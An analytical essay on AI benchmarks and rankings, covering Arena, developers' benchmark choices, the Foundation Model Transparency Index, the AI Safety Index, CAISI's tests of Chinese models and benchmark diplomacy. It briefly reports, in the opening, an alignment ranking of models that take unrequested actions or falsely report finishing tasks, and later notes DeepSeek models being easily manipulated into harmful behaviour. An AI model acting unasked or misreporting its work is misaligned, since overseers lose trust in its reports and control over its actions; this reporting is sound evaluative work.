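Arena has begun to rank models on alignment as well as popularity, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. The new ranking covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. "Alignment" is a contested idea, and a ranking like this could make it seem like a concrete, measurable thing, much as the World Bank's indicators did with the rule of law.

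Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gives the rules as of April 30, 2026, addresses some of the criticism. If a company gets a score before release, the model it releases must be the one that voters saw, or Arena removes it from the list. Arena treats a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also now has a public list of retired models. But companies may still test several variants in private, receive the results and the conversations, and withdraw the variants that do badly. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time, but the rules include neither change.

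### The companies choose their tests

There is good evidence for seeing the companies as the ones in charge, rather than as governments competing for a better place. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. (They chose the developers partly by Arena rank, which makes the researchers third-party users of the ranking too.) The 139 releases mentioned 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in just one release. A reader comparing two companies' new models will therefore often find few scores in common.

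Even when companies use the same test, they describe it differently. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai called it a test of reasoning in some releases, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Broome and Quirk describe benchmarkers who turn a contested idea into a number, whereas here the companies being measured took an existing score and chose which idea it stood for.

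Companies also help write the tests. Across all the benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers had wholly or partly made 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A company can also fund a test, which is less visible. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and that both organizations kept this secret until OpenAI had used the test to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, though this doesn't show that it did.

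Criticism of a test seems to make little difference to its use. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult academic questions that appeared in 2025. That July, FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed its text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. Developers kept using the exam, and more than 60% of its mentions in Baack and colleagues' data came after the review. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the review came around the middle of the exam's first year and a large share of the mentions would have come later anyway. Chemistry, biology and medicine also make up only about 18% of the exam, so the disputed answers are about 5% of the total, and a company could reasonably have kept using it.

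### Pressure or marketing?

The figure of 63.2% makes the field look more fragmented than it is. It is a share of benchmarks, so a test that one company mentioned once counts as much as the most popular test. The most popular, AIME 2025, is an American mathematics contest for high-school students, and it appeared in 46.8% of the announcements Baack and colleagues analysed. Nearly three-quarters of announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. The most likely explanation is that every company feels pressure to report a few common tests, because leaving them out would look like an admission of weakness, while the many less common tests are mostly marketing. AIME also fits Broome and Quirk's point that users can matter more than producers, since its organisers meant to test students and had no plan to rank AI companies.

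Governments and AI companies both boast about the rankings in which they do well. But an AI company can leave a bad score out of its announcement, whereas Russia could not take itself out of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Arena is closer to a country ranking in this respect, because once it starts testing a public model, its rules require it to finish and publish the score.

There is strong evidence that companies optimise their scores. Meta tested 27 variants and entered a special version of Maverick, and its former chief scientist has said that the team used different models for different benchmarks. It is much harder to establish whether scores change what companies research or build. The best evidence is that Arena and its critics agree that it helps companies choose between models. Singh and colleagues say that developers usually finish with several candidates, each better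 at different things, and that a clear lead on Arena can decide which one they release. LMArena says that it helps companies identify their best models. If so, the votes affect which model the public gets, although most of the research is over by then.

Baack and colleagues found that during 2025, company announcements featured fewer tests of mathematics and coding, and more tests of whether a model can plan and use software tools. All 12 of the planning benchmarks in the data dated from that year. The new tests may have led companies to build agents, but it is at least as likely that companies had already decided to build agents and wanted scores to advertise them with. The dates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Internal records might, if they showed a company setting a benchmark score as a training goal or dropping a project because it didn't improve a score, but companies rarely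 publish such records.

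## Rankings by universities, campaign groups and governments

Universities, campaign groups and governments now publish grades of AI companies. A company can leave a bad benchmark score out of its announcement, but it can't stop outsiders from grading it. These grades are closer to Broome and Quirk's own cases than ImageNet or Chatbot Arena are, because most are based on how an organisation behaves and some come from governments.

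### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people build other products on. Since 2023, researchers led from Stanford University have published three editions of an index that scores the companies behind these models on how much they disclose. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers said they wanted to encourage developers to share more information, so they intended reactivity from the start.

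*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 are about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 are about the model itself and its release; and 36 are about how people use it afterwards. One indicator covers how much water the final training run used, and another covers the five largest government contracts.

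A company earns the point by disclosing the information, so one that reports very high water use gets it even if another that uses little water but keeps its figure private does not. Two researchers score each indicator separately (in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time) and resolve disagreements by discussion. The company then sees its provisional score and can reply. In 2025 scores rose by 9.7 points on average at this stage, mostly because companies clarified or added to their disclosures.

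| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports written by the companies | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six by the researchers | 41 | 95 | 14 |

In 2023 Meta came first and Amazon last. In 2025 IBM came first, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place. That edition was the first to include Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

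### What companies disclosed, and what they took back

For the second edition, the researchers asked 19 developers to write reports covering every indicator, and 14 did, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). On average, each company revealed new information on 16.6 indicators. Several said for the first time how much computing power they had used in training, or explained how they enforced their rules for users.

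This is more direct evidence of reactivity than we have for most country rankings, because the companies put the new facts in documents they had written for the index. But it doesn't show how much the ranking itself mattered, since the companies might have given some of the same answers to a Stanford questionnaire with no ranking attached.

Many of the gains did not last. In 2025 the researchers approached 23 companies, and only seven agreed to write a report. One that declined said its team was too busy. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31. Some withheld facts they had given a year earlier. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google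 argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods.

Stanford's institute for AI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, though it also noted that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were the same as before. Many were stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The models assessed also changed. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, but the researchers had assessed a model with public weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

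The way the researchers collected information probably mattered even more. For six companies, they had to write the reports themselves using only public information, and those companies averaged 25 points. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, not far below the 2024 average of 58, when every company wrote its own. Much of the fall in the average therefore reflects which companies took part. Even so, five of those seven scored lower than in 2024. The average hides this because IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, made large gains.

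Six companies appear in all three editions. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, despite the stricter criteria. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had been at the bottom of this group, gained the most, while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. One explanation is that companies disclose more when a low rank embarrasses them but have little reason to continue once they rank highly. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers may similarly want to avoid the bottom but see no benefit in reaching the top, since the five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored between 31 and 46. But xAI and Midjourney seem willing to accept a score of 14, and six companies are too few to establish a pattern.

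IBM had a commercial reason to do well on the index. It sells AI mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third. These customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, and IBM advertises "enterprise-grade trust" to them. They may be the third-party users who give the index whatever influence it has, although nobody has tested whether they read it. IBM also took care to format almost all its answers like the researchers' examples.

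### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, ranks AI companies on their safety practices. A panel of independent experts gives each company letter grades, as in a school report. The first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C, Meta got an F and the other four got a D+ or lower. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post. But an F is hard to see as anything but shaming, and Broome and Quirk would expect such a grade to work by embarrassing the company.

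The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the section on existential safety, which concerns the control of AI that could threaten humanity, no company scored above a D+.

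Since the previous edition, in late 2025, Meta's grade had risen and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Regular grading did not stop these companies, the four highest-ranked, from retreating. They might have retreated further without it, but there is little sign that the grades changed any company's policy.

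The overall grade also combines very different things, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grade does not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A customer who chose a model by its maker's grade would be treating a combined score for the company as a measure of the model's safety, a mistake that commensuration encourages.

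### The American government's tests of Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its comparisons are statecraft in Broome and Quirk's typology, like the Trafficking in Persons Report, although CAISI also tests American models.

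In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost. DeepSeek's models were much easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour, and repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI's announcement gave no corresponding figure for narratives that favour the American government.

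Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The security findings are a good reason to be careful with those three models, but they don't support a claim about foreign AI in general, because CAISI tested only one foreign company. The comparison also left out DeepSeek's new V3.2 model, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted. Careful testing takes time, so a government's verdict on a model can be out of date when it appears.

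CAISI has since evaluated several newer Chinese models. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, CAISI treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

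If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 more points triples the odds of success, for example from 50% to 75%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

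A lag in months is easy to understand and repeat, but it hides how much the gap varied between subjects, as some of the results show.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
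| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek had published its own comparison, on tests it had chosen, in which V4 Pro was roughly level with American models only two months older. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not pick them by their results. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, and DeepSeek can't make the same claim about its own tests. But CAISI still chose to count cybersecurity as much as mathematics, and a different weighting would have given a different lag. CAISI also built the cybersecurity and software tests itself, and it estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from part of the test. PortBench is not public, so outsiders can't check it. The Fund for Peace also kept its sources private, but CAISI has a better reason, because a developer could train its model on a published test.

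CAISI has also published results that don't fit Lutnick's message. V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

The Trafficking in Persons Report is meant to change what the graded governments do, but CAISI's comparisons seem aimed more at American buyers and policymakers than at DeepSeek. Some policymakers have used them. Budd (2026), a US senator, cited the first DeepSeek evaluation in a letter on the government's capacity to evaluate AI, copied to the treasury and commerce secretaries and the director of the National Security Agency. Buyers have been harder to persuade. In November 2026 a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee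 (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The report compared them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress had warned against it.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The Chinese editors who translated its proposal, in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), object that invoking such security threats is mainly a way to lobby the American government for action against China. Lutnick's remarks give them some support, but a model that is easy to misuse remains so whatever the tester's motive. A 72-hour deadline would leave little time to test a model properly.

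### When a score gains legal effect

A benchmark score stops being a purely symbolic judgement once a law or purchasing rule refers to it. This happened to Freedom House's scores when an American aid agency adopted them.

The European Union's AI Act moves partly in this direction. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it sets no score that a system must reach. Branford and Kraft read it more strictly, saying that it requires the benchmarking of all three and that the results determine whether a company may sell the system. The Act also lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to fall under stricter rules. Regulators will have to decide what "appropriate" means, and whoever makes the tests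 they rely on will influence what companies can sell.

Many existing tests are not ready for that role. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Branford and Kraft also describe RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of offensive language that depends on an outside scoring tool, Perspective API, which is due to shut down. A law that named such a test would have to be amended when the tool shut down.

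Wan and colleagues, who produce the Transparency Index, say its first edition influenced the AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. They in turn matched their 2025 indicators to the EU's template for the summary of training data that developers must now publish. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also co-wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A legal duty could sustain disclosure for longer than the ranking did, because OpenAI could stop naming its computing provider and lose one point, whereas breaking the AI Act can bring a fine.

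Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, worry about who gains authority when evaluations become a tool of government. They draw on the history of technical standards, such as those for food safety and medical devices. Most standards are voluntary, and people accept them largely because of how they are made. The International Organization for Standardization has voting procedures and rules for balancing the interests represented. An evaluation normally checks whether a product meets a standard that people have already agreed on. They argue that in AI the evaluation comes first and takes the standard's place, even though nobody has agreed on what the product should achieve.

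Companies benefit from this confusion because, if people treat an evaluation as being as good as a standard, a company that writes evaluations looks like an expert on whatever they cover. Abdu and Jacobs's main example is OpenAI, which says it leads the way in safety and points to its work on child protection, bias and elections. These are political and moral questions on which many other people have more expertise. The argument fits Broome and Quirk's account of reification, though Abdu and Jacobs do not draw on it. Here both the benchmarker and the ranked company gain authority, often because they are the same company.

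Their evidence shows how companies talk but is weaker on whether the talk persuades anyone. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling a Senate subcommittee that AI testing needed funding and was far less developed than the testing of cars and aeroplanes. They take this as a case for delaying regulation. But in the same passage Amodei says the funding is needed so that "a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", which sounds more like preparing for regulation.

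Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to agree on standards first and then design evaluations to fit them, with help from specialists in the harms concerned and from the people affected. They don't expect this to remove the politics. Some benchmarkers already acknowledge the politics. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the abstract reasoning test in CAISI's comparison, has described benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers" and said that they shape security and procurement decisions.

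### The case for benchmarks between states

Shared benchmarks may do the most good in diplomacy. In *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes them as a confidence-building measure for military AI. The United States and the Soviet Union took such measures during the Cold War to reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear war. Rival governments have a similar interest in knowing that each other's AI works as expected, because an early-warning system that mistakes something harmless for a missile is dangerous to both sides.

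Reynolds suggests that experts from several countries should write the tests together. Some tests could check whether a model that advises on foreign policy tends to recommend escalation, and others whether a system complies with the laws of war. If rival states did write the tests together, this would answer much of Abdu and Jacobs's complaint, because the states would have agreed on the tests before any system was scored.

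Reynolds acknowledges that the difficulty is verification. A government may hide a system that does badly, or refuse to take part because the results would reveal what it can do. He hopes that repeated dealings would make cooperation easier, but he doesn't explain how one state could check that another had tested the system it actually uses. Meta entered a special version of Maverick on Chatbot Arena, which shows how easily a test can cover the wrong model, even with much less at stake.

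Reynolds also wants the United States to lead the effort and so advance its own interests, which may put other countries off. Deshmukh (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, a commentary for an Indian think tank, argues that countries should be able to design and audit their own tests, which she calls "evaluation sovereignty". Her best example is that Western fairness tests are poor at detecting caste stereotypes. National tests would catch more of these problems, but if every country used only its own, governments would lose the common measure that Reynolds's proposal depends on.

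Some governments already test models together. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But in that case two allies assessed a third country's product, whereas Reynolds's proposal would need China to help write the test.
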